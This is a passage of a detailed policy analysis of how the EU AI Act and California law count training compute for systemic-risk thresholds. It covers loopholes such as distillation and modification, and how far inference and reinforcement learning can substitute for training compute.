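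The Commission had outside advice on many of these points. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposed counting all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters and exempting the rest. Heim, who had argued for using compute as a first filter, was a co-author. The Commission's rules are stricter than the proposal in places, most clearly on synthetic data.

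### Reinforcement learning

The Commission's guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, although developers have spent much more on it since 2024. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, which is inference, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters based on the results. The adjustment clearly counts toward the threshold, but if the attempts did not, most of the computation could go unmeasured.

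AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves were useful only for training that program at that stage.

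Language models show a milder version of the same effect. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, a third of the 6N for training on one. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each and the developer trains it on the best 10:

generating: 2N × 100,000 = 200,000N

training: 6N × 10,000 = 60,000N

About 77 percent of the computation went into generating answers, most of which the developer discarded. The Commission uses the same numbers, 100 samples with 10 kept, to explain its rule on synthetic data, and tells providers to count the computation for all 100. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning are very similar, so it would make sense to count all of them too. But the Commission has not said so, and a developer that wanted a lower figure could point that out.

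California's law explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward the compute total but leaves open whether that includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts during training.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Under the EU rules, developers don't have to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data. The Commission exempts it because a developer that collects text from the web can't tell which of it came from a model or how much compute that took. But the exemption also covers data that the developer produced. A company could generate a data set, publish it and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which makes this unattractive for valuable data.

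The rule applies to any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, whoever made it, but the compute is harder to count when a company buys the data, because the seller may not disclose how it was made. Erben and colleagues wanted the same treatment for companies that buy such data and companies that make it. They recommended leaving out the compute used to generate reusable data, though they conceded that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

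Distillation is where the official figure can differ most from the computation behind a model. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations,

six times the EU threshold. The teacher then writes 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a smaller model:

2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

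The smaller model's total includes the second figure but not the first. If its own training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, its official total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 6.5 × 10²⁵.

The exclusion applies even when the teacher is the developer's own model. If the developer also sells the teacher in the EU, it has separate systemic-risk duties for that model. If the teacher never leaves the company, the developer may have no such duties for it, because the Act exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. It is unclear whether producing training data is such a process.

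One argument for not counting a teacher model's compute is that a single teacher can help train dozens of small models, and adding all of its training compute to each would put weak models above the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much a teacher's training contributes to the quality of the models it helps train.

### Merged models and failed runs

Developers can also combine the parameters of finished models, for example by averaging them. The Commission counts the computation that went into each one. Erben and colleagues find that merging generally brings diminishing returns, so this total can overstate the gain from merging. They would count any shared starting model once and add the extra training that each version received.

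Erben and colleagues were more lenient when a developer assembles existing models into a mixture of experts, and suggested counting only the largest. Ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ operations each would then count as 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, instead of the 9 × 10²⁵ counted under the Commission's rule. They acknowledged that developers could use this approach to hide computation, but had seen no evidence that anyone was doing so.

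The count excludes failed experiments and exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method, because both improve the model only through what people learn from them. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute to find a better method and then apply it in a smaller final run. A displacement tax worked the same way, since the fuel engineers burned on the test bench did not add to the engine's size.

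A failed experiment differs little from a discarded sample, but the two are counted differently. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count, but none count if it generates them in an experiment that fails and keeps none.

### How exact the figure has to be

Providers can count operations from the model's design, using the 6ND formula, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission lets providers choose either method.

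It also accepts an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations meets this standard if the true total is between 5.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵. Any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ could therefore belong to a model that exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, even if the developer made no false declaration, whereas a 1,998 cc engine is clearly under a 2,000 cc limit.

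Post-training matters most in this range. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training, has room for only about 3 × 10²³ more before it reaches 10²⁵. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20 percent of an earlier model's (R1's) training compute on post-training. The same share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, though DeepSeek may have used a different share.

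A developer can't reset the count by renaming an updated model. The Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, including training after release, as part of that model's lifecycle. A provider whose first estimate is below 10²⁵ must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if later training raises it above that threshold.

Compute thresholds count all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so using lower precision saves time and money but does not reduce the number of operations counted.

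### When another company changes the model

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained. The Commission did not want small changes to bring a provider's duties, so under its rule a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too.

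The Commission made the rule relative to the original model's training compute because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. A company can therefore do a great deal of training without becoming a provider. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ has added 30 percent and stays below the one-third threshold, but a company that trains a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10²⁵ has to notify the Commission.

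If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that publishes its training compute may therefore spare its customers some duties.

The rule also leaves a gap just above the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and an independent company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The resulting model has had 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations of training. But the first company does not have to count the second company's work, and the second has added only 22 percent, so neither would normally have systemic-risk duties. The gap is narrow. The original must be below 10²⁵ and the addition can be no more than a third of it, so with a single modifier the total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10²⁵. The first company can't use this gap by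 hiring the second, because work done on a provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

SB 1047 would have used a fixed figure instead. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

When the Commission wrote the rule in 2025, it expected few companies to reach a third and described the rule as mainly a provision for the future.

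### A presumption that works in both directions

An AI developer can argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, whereas an Italian buyer could not escape the luxury rate by showing that a 2.1-litre car was slow. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act only presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can include evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

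The provider has to prove its case. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and advises providers to describe the model's design and data. It also considers how far the model is above the threshold. Safeguards don't help the provider's case, because the Commission regards a dangerous model as dangerous even if its safeguards are good. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

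The standard moves as AI improves. A model that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations might have been among the most advanced in 2023 but be far behind now, so its provider could reasonably argue that it no longer meets the standard. The threshold is therefore less crude than it seems when applied to models above it.

Under the Act, a model with high-impact capabilities is a systemic-risk model even if it used less compute than the threshold. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash might qualify based on its benchmark results. But the Commission still has to specify the tests for such capabilities in further legislation. Until it does, no capability result obliges a provider to notify it under its guidelines, so the duty to notify depends only on compute, apart from the rule on modified models.

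The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act, lists criteria that include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

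Designation weakens the incentive to stay just below 10²⁵ but does not remove it, because a designated provider takes on the duties only when it learns of the decision. A provider that crosses the threshold without telling the Commission has those duties from the day it crossed and can also be fined.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The Commission's page on Article 52 describes this duty but lists no models, so it is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated one below the threshold.

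### The dispute over raising the figure

The European Commission can change the threshold by itself, through a delegated act, without reopening the law, and it can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, mentions both a different figure and additional thresholds as possibilities.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany want the figure raised to reduce the burden on their companies. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, have also supported a revision.

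Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶. They thought the threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10²⁵ would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ by various dates up to August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to plan for. The regulator's capacity is limited in any case, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

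More efficient training methods are a reason to lower the threshold instead. Erben and colleagues recognised this but expected training runs to keep growing at their recent pace, which would keep the most capable models well above the threshold. They warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving models without using much more computation, but saw no sign of this in 2025.

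Anthropic's figures for 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. If the threshold were 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released that year. The Commission would then have to designate some of the strongest models on the market, which would use the staff time that a higher threshold was meant to save.

So far the Commission has reviewed the figure without changing it. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold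 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

The simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, it postpones some of the AI Act's deadlines and clarifies how parts of the Act apply. The Commission's consolidated text of that date shows no change to Article 52, which governs notification, rebuttal and designation. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

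California's procedure is slower. From January 2027, a state department must advise each year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

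## Can computing at the time of use replace training?

A developer can keep its training compute under a threshold and still have the finished model use more compute on each question, which the threshold doesn't count. This extra inference costs money on every answer, whereas a car buyer paid for a turbocharger only once.

### Ways to use more inference

The simplest way to use more computing at the time of use is to let the model reason for longer. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so it can do little computation on a hard question if it has to answer in one word. If it writes out its working first, it repeats that arithmetic for every token it writes, and each step can build on the last or correct an earlier mistake. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models", which developers train to work this way. Longer reasoning helps little when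 the model lacks a fact it needs, and it can take the model further from the right answer if later steps rest on an early error.

A developer can also have the model attempt the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99 percent. But p varies from question to question, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that putting the average p into the formula overstates the gain. Suppose that each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success on half the questions in a test, and the model never succeeds on the other half. The average p is 10 percent, so the formula predicts a score of 65 percent after ten attempts and over 99 percent after 50. The true scores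 are 45 and 50 percent, and further attempts add nothing.

A correct answer among 100 is also useless unless something can identify it. In programming, a computer can run each attempt against a set of tests, and in mathematics it can check a formal proof. Without a checker, the developer can choose the most common answer. This works if 40 percent of attempts are right and the rest are scattered among many wrong answers, but if 45 percent make the same mistake, the developer will choose that mistake, and more attempts only make this more certain.

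A second model can act as judge instead, but it makes mistakes too. Using a simplified mathematical model of this case, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra attempts are a better use of computation than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, and that the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

In search, a program evaluates unfinished answers. It explores several possible next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and spends more computation on the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that the Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 without search, about professional level, and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one. Go suits search because the rules fix every legal move and each game has a clear winner. It is much harder to estimate whether a half-finished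 legal argument or business plan is promising.

Developers can also divide a task among several copies of a model, called agents, that work in parallel and check one another's results. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, notes that even a single agent's task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with long reasoning. Teams help most when a task splits into independent parts, because extra agents have to wait if each step needs the result of the one before. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, many of these teams relied on elaborate prompts in August 2025, and Epoch's researchers expected developers to start training agents to work together.

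### Exchange rates from 2023

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives the most widely used estimates of how much training these methods can replace. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more inference compute usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance tends to level off. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute saves three to four in training.

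These multiples are relative to the inference compute that a model with a given amount of training compute would normally use. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes C = 6N × 20N = 120N² operations. Inference takes 2N operations per token, or about 0.18 × √C. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, that is 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, which Pistillo and Villalobos round to 10¹¹.

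The estimates come from work that Villalobos and David Atkinson published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table, which lists the estimated limit of each technique. Three of its rows, shown here as multiples, cover replacing training with inference.

| Technique | Greatest cut in training compute | Extra inference needed |
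|---|---|---|
| Search, as in game-playing programs | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that each technique saves about one order of magnitude, so saving two generally means combining techniques. The largest saving in their table is 1,000-fold, for answers that are easy to check. The range that Pistillo and Villalobos give for mathematics and coding has a higher top end.

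Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate their rates for trading inference compute against training compute with two sets of results, from DeepMind's 2022 programming system AlphaCode and a 2024 study of repeated sampling. In mathematics, ten times as many attempts improved scores about as much as five times the training compute. In coding, 1,000 times the inference compute was worth a little over 100 times the training compute. Unlike current models, these systems did not reason at length, so the figures are better treated as historical than as current rates.

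### Measurements since reasoning models arrived

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they probably came from. It fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. On science and mathematics tests, the estimate was about ten times as much, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times.

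Only part of that gain comes from inference. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, which let the researchers separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, each matching roughly a threefold increase in training compute. The longer reasoning used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If that rate held, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute through longer reasoning alone would take 100 to 400 times as many tokens. This makes longer reasoning an inefficient substitute for training, though the estimate rests on one pair of models and a guess about how Anthropic made them.

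*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a larger comparison, found a better rate. It grouped models by estimated training compute and compared the best scores at each level of token use. It was done for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70 percent, while those trained with ten times as much compute needed about 111,000.

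Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, although the two token counts differ only 14-fold. Each token also takes fewer operations on a smaller model. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the training compute is about a third of the size, so 14 times the tokens would take only four or five times the operations. But the models that use the most tokens tend to be ones trained to reason, so some of the apparent gain from inference probably comes from that training.

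| Estimate | Extra inference to replace a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|
| Many attempts, costly to check (2023) | 28-fold |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 10- to 32-fold |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 18- to 100-fold |
| Epoch AI, longer reasoning alone | 100- to 400-fold, in tokens |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14- to 25-fold, in tokens |

The first three rows share an origin, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They do show that replacing a given amount of training compute takes at least as much inference compute in mathematics and coding as it does elsewhere. The difference is that inference can replace more training in these two fields before the substitution stops.

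A model can also use computing at inference to look things up. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Letting the model retrieve relevant documents improved its score as much as training it with about 3.6 times the compute would have. Adding other methods, including a vote among several answers, raised that multiple to at least 11.

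Caparelli Piochi offers DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model below the EU threshold that uses long reasoning to match one above it. R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and equalled o1's reported performance. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably came from GPT-4o, which took about ten times as much compute to train. But o1 also reasons at length, so long reasoning can't explain how R1 matched it with less training. The comparison is better evidence that DeepSeek's training methods were efficient.

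Extra inference can even widen the gap between large and small models. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every level of token use. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model's advantage per token tended to be greatest on the harder tests, which are closer to the abilities that worry lawmakers.

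### How many answers use up the saving?

Suppose a developer can train either of two dense models. The large one has 200 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the EU threshold. The small one has a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, so it needs 1.8 × 10²³ operations, a hundredth as much. At 2N operations per token, an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens costs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations on the large model and 4 × 10¹³ on the small one.

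At the rate Pistillo and Villalobos give for most tasks, the small model can match the large one if it uses 100 to 1,000 times its usual inference compute.

| Operations | Large model | Small model, 100 times the inference | Small model, 1,000 times the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| One answer | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Training and 1 million answers | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²³ |
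| Training and 10 billion answers | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |

The small model saves about 1.78 × 10²⁵ operations in training. At 100 times the inference, each answer costs 3.6 × 10¹⁵ more than on the large model, so the saving lasts for

1.78 × 10²⁵ / 3.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 billion answers.

At 1,000 times the inference, the saving lasts for about 0.45 billion answers. Epoch AI cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 100 million answers of this length. At that rate, the saving would be gone in 50 days at 100 times the inference and in less than five days at 1,000 times. But a laboratory with a million hard problems would use about an eightieth of the computation that the large model requires, even at 1,000 times the inference.

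Even an answer that takes 4 × 10¹⁶ operations costs only about three cents at Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations, compared with 0.03 cents for an ordinary answer from the large model. The real price would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

The example assumes that the exchange rate holds for these models and tasks, that checking the answers takes no computation, and that the extra computation goes into generating more tokens, each requiring the same amount. The last assumption fails for very long reasoning, because each new token takes more computation as the preceding text grows. The example also leaves out the user's prompt. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts input as well as output in the computation for each attempt. If every attempt included a prompt as long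 as its answer, both models would need twice as much computation per answer, and the saving would run out after half as many answers.

When a computer can check the answers, extra inference can make up for a larger cut in training, but each answer takes more compute. A model with a thousandth of the large one's training compute would have about 6.3 billion parameters, if parameters and data shrank in the same proportion. If it used 100,000 times its usual inference compute, each answer would take 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the compute saved in training would cover about 14 million answers. At a million times, it would cover 1.4 million, which is far too few for a chatbot but plenty for a company looking for flaws in software.

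A developer can also vary the amount of inference by question. If it gives 1,000 times the usual inference to one question in a hundred and the usual amount to the rest, the small model's average answer takes 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, only 10 percent more than the large model's. The extra inference then takes about 450 billion answers to use up the compute saved in training. Users would get the small model's weaker answers on the other 99 percent of questions, but they might not notice if those questions were easy.

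### Why popular models get more training

For a heavily used product, adding training to reduce inference often minimizes total compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If a tenfold increase in one can make up for a tenfold cut in the other, the laboratory could use 10 units on each and get the same quality with 20 units instead of 101.

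The usual method is to train a smaller model on more data than the standard rule suggests. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer that plans a model of 13 billion parameters and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens in use. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer would reach the same quality and reduce total compute by 17 percent, because it takes less compute to run. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have steadily shrunk, by about 42 percent a year, relative to the size the standard rule recommends. For these products, commercial pressure raises training compute, which is the figure the law measures, whereas the displacement tax gave Italian car makers a strong reason to make engines smaller.

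Developers that plan to make many attempts per question also gain from small models. Roberts and colleagues fitted a joint formula for training and repeated sampling to 106 models of up to 901 million parameters. For the same training compute, they found it best to train a much smaller model on much more text, because each attempt then takes less compute and the model can make more of them. A model of 100 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens has the same official total as the large model in the example above, 1.8 × 10²⁵, but can make two attempts with the compute the large model uses for one. Both designs therefore fall on the same side of any compute threshold. The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, so the best proportions for a frontier model may differ.

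Capacity also limits how much inference a popular product can use. If every answer takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many requests. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens in May 2026 was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Prices have still fallen quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by another calculation. Ordinary users may be able to afford inference that only a laboratory would have paid for a year earlier.

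### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in March 2025 that inference could break the whole approach of governing AI by training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from the purpose of a threshold, which is to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that could not be. That works only if a model below the line stays less capable than those above it. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for how far inference can lift a model:

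effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times the inference would perform like one trained with close to 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). That is well above California's threshold, although the model's official count would be a tenth of the EU's.

Even at a high cost per answer, a user with a few important tasks could pay for 100,000 times the inference on those alone. Someone who wants help with a weapon has only a few questions to ask. If the model's weights are public, that person can also decide how much inference to use, whatever the developer intended. Ord adds that the law can't simply count inference toward the compute total, because the classification would then depend on how each person uses the model. A government would then be regulating how people use the model instead of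 the model itself.

By October 2025 Ord had softened the claim. In the later paper he wrote that inference complicates thresholds but that they need not be abandoned, since large models also benefit from extra inference and the most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training. He also mentioned a lower threshold for models whose developers have prepared them for long reasoning.

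Large models also benefit from computing at the time of use, but whether that keeps a training threshold useful depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold that still identifies the leading models works even if every model improves. But if lawmakers are worried about a fixed danger, such as the ability to break into a power grid, a smaller model that reaches that level is already dangerous, even if a larger one would be better at it.

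### Plateaus, checkable answers and training to reason

Ord's example needs four orders of magnitude of useful extra inference, but Pistillo and Villalobos expect gains on most tasks to level off after two or three. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period studied and concluded that training still limits what inference can achieve. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise limits the trade between training and inference to a range that is often a few orders of magnitude. Even where gains don't level off, the compute needed for further progress rises steeply. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if inference multiplies the effect of training, exponential growth in inference runs into similar diminishing returns.

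Plateaus in the gains from inference limit how far below a threshold a model can be and still catch up, but the range is still wide. If inference can replace at most two orders of magnitude of training, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations can still match one at the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and only models trained with less than 10²³ are too far below it.

The point at which more compute stops helping is also rising. Ord noted that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla found that on most tests newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Repeated sampling, which that study did not cover, may extend the range further. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) reported in November that some models now keep improving well beyond the most compute they ever used on a single task in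 training. Tillman regards this as a recent development that laboratories are still learning to exploit, partly through teams of agents. The 2023 limits are therefore a weak basis for a legal threshold meant to last for years.

The need for checkable answers is a firmer limit, although it affects fewer tasks than one might expect. Epoch AI found essentially no gain for reasoning models on about 10 percent of the tests it examined. Reasoning models showed little improvement at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. The share of everyday work that gains little is probably larger, because most benchmarks have definite answers, which favours reasoning models.

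Some dangerous work is easy to check. Someone attacking a computer system, for example, can see whether the attack worked. Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical hacking agent built on a model below the threshold. The agent scores as safe in a single short test but becomes dangerous when it can probe a system repeatedly and look up newly published flaws. Someone trying to make a biological weapon can't easily test 100,000 recipes, because each test requires laboratory work. Long reasoning might still help with the planning, but the largest multiples in the 2023 table would not apply.

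Finally, a model usually needs further training to make good use of long reasoning, and that training has to suit the way people will use the model. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) predicts that a model tuned for 64 attempts per question will overtake one tuned for 16 only once each can make at least 32 attempts. Both the AI Act and California's law count post-training, so preparing a model for heavy inference adds to its official compute total.

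The extra training can be small, though. Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the ordinary models they were built on. A developer with a model at 8 × 10²⁴ operations could add that much and stay below 10²⁵. An independent company could add the same share to someone else's open model and stay well below the Commission's one-third limit for modified models.

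## What can post-training, distillation and better methods add?

A developer can get more out of a given amount of pre-training by having the model reason longer when it is used, or by training it further with reinforcement learning. The computation for reinforcement learning counts toward the thresholds in Europe and California, but it may add more capability per operation than pre-training does. A developer can also train the model on a larger model's outputs, so that much of the computation behind its abilities went into the larger model. Researchers may also find a method that gets more capability from the same number of operations, which leaves no extra computation to count.

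### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

A pre-trained model has only learned to continue text. Given a hard mathematics problem, it may write a plausible answer straight away, as many web pages do. The developer turns it into a reasoning model by setting it problems whose answers a program can check and letting it write out its working.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at one problem and gets 4 right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. One common method subtracts that average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely.

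Habits such as checking a step or abandoning a poor approach become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often, so nobody has to write down how to reason. But if all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore needs enough ability from pre-training to succeed some of the time.

Post-training can have a large effect. R1-Zero, an experimental DeepSeek model, solved 10 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps, according to a 2025 article Epoch AI wrote with staff of Google DeepMind. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

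### GPT-4o and o1

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can help distinguish the effects of the two stages. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published for its models with those models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

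| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models have practically the same loss. This similarity supports Epoch AI's view that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. OpenAI improved GPT-4.5, by contrast, mainly through more pre-training. According to Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), GPT-4.5 extended pre-training by another factor of ten after GPT-4. It has a clearly lower loss than o1, but it also scores lower.

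Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their figures can't be compared. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, which may flatter Claude. This doesn't affect the ranking within OpenAI's models, and public benchmarks give the same order. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

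score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise as C passes D. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4o came out at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. The best available models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so the step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth about 11 months of progress at the frontier.

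Training accounts for only part of that step, because o1 also writes far more tokens per answer. Epoch AI attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to reasoning training and half to longer reasoning. If o1 was similar, roughly half of its advantage came from longer reasoning, which doesn't count toward a training compute threshold.

### Is reinforcement learning cheap or inefficient?

Epoch AI argues that an operation spent on reasoning training adds more capability than one spent on pre-training. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and o1 at its highest setting scored 77. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. GPQA scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so 10 percent more pre-training would have added

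12 × log₁₀(1.1) ≈ 0.5 points,
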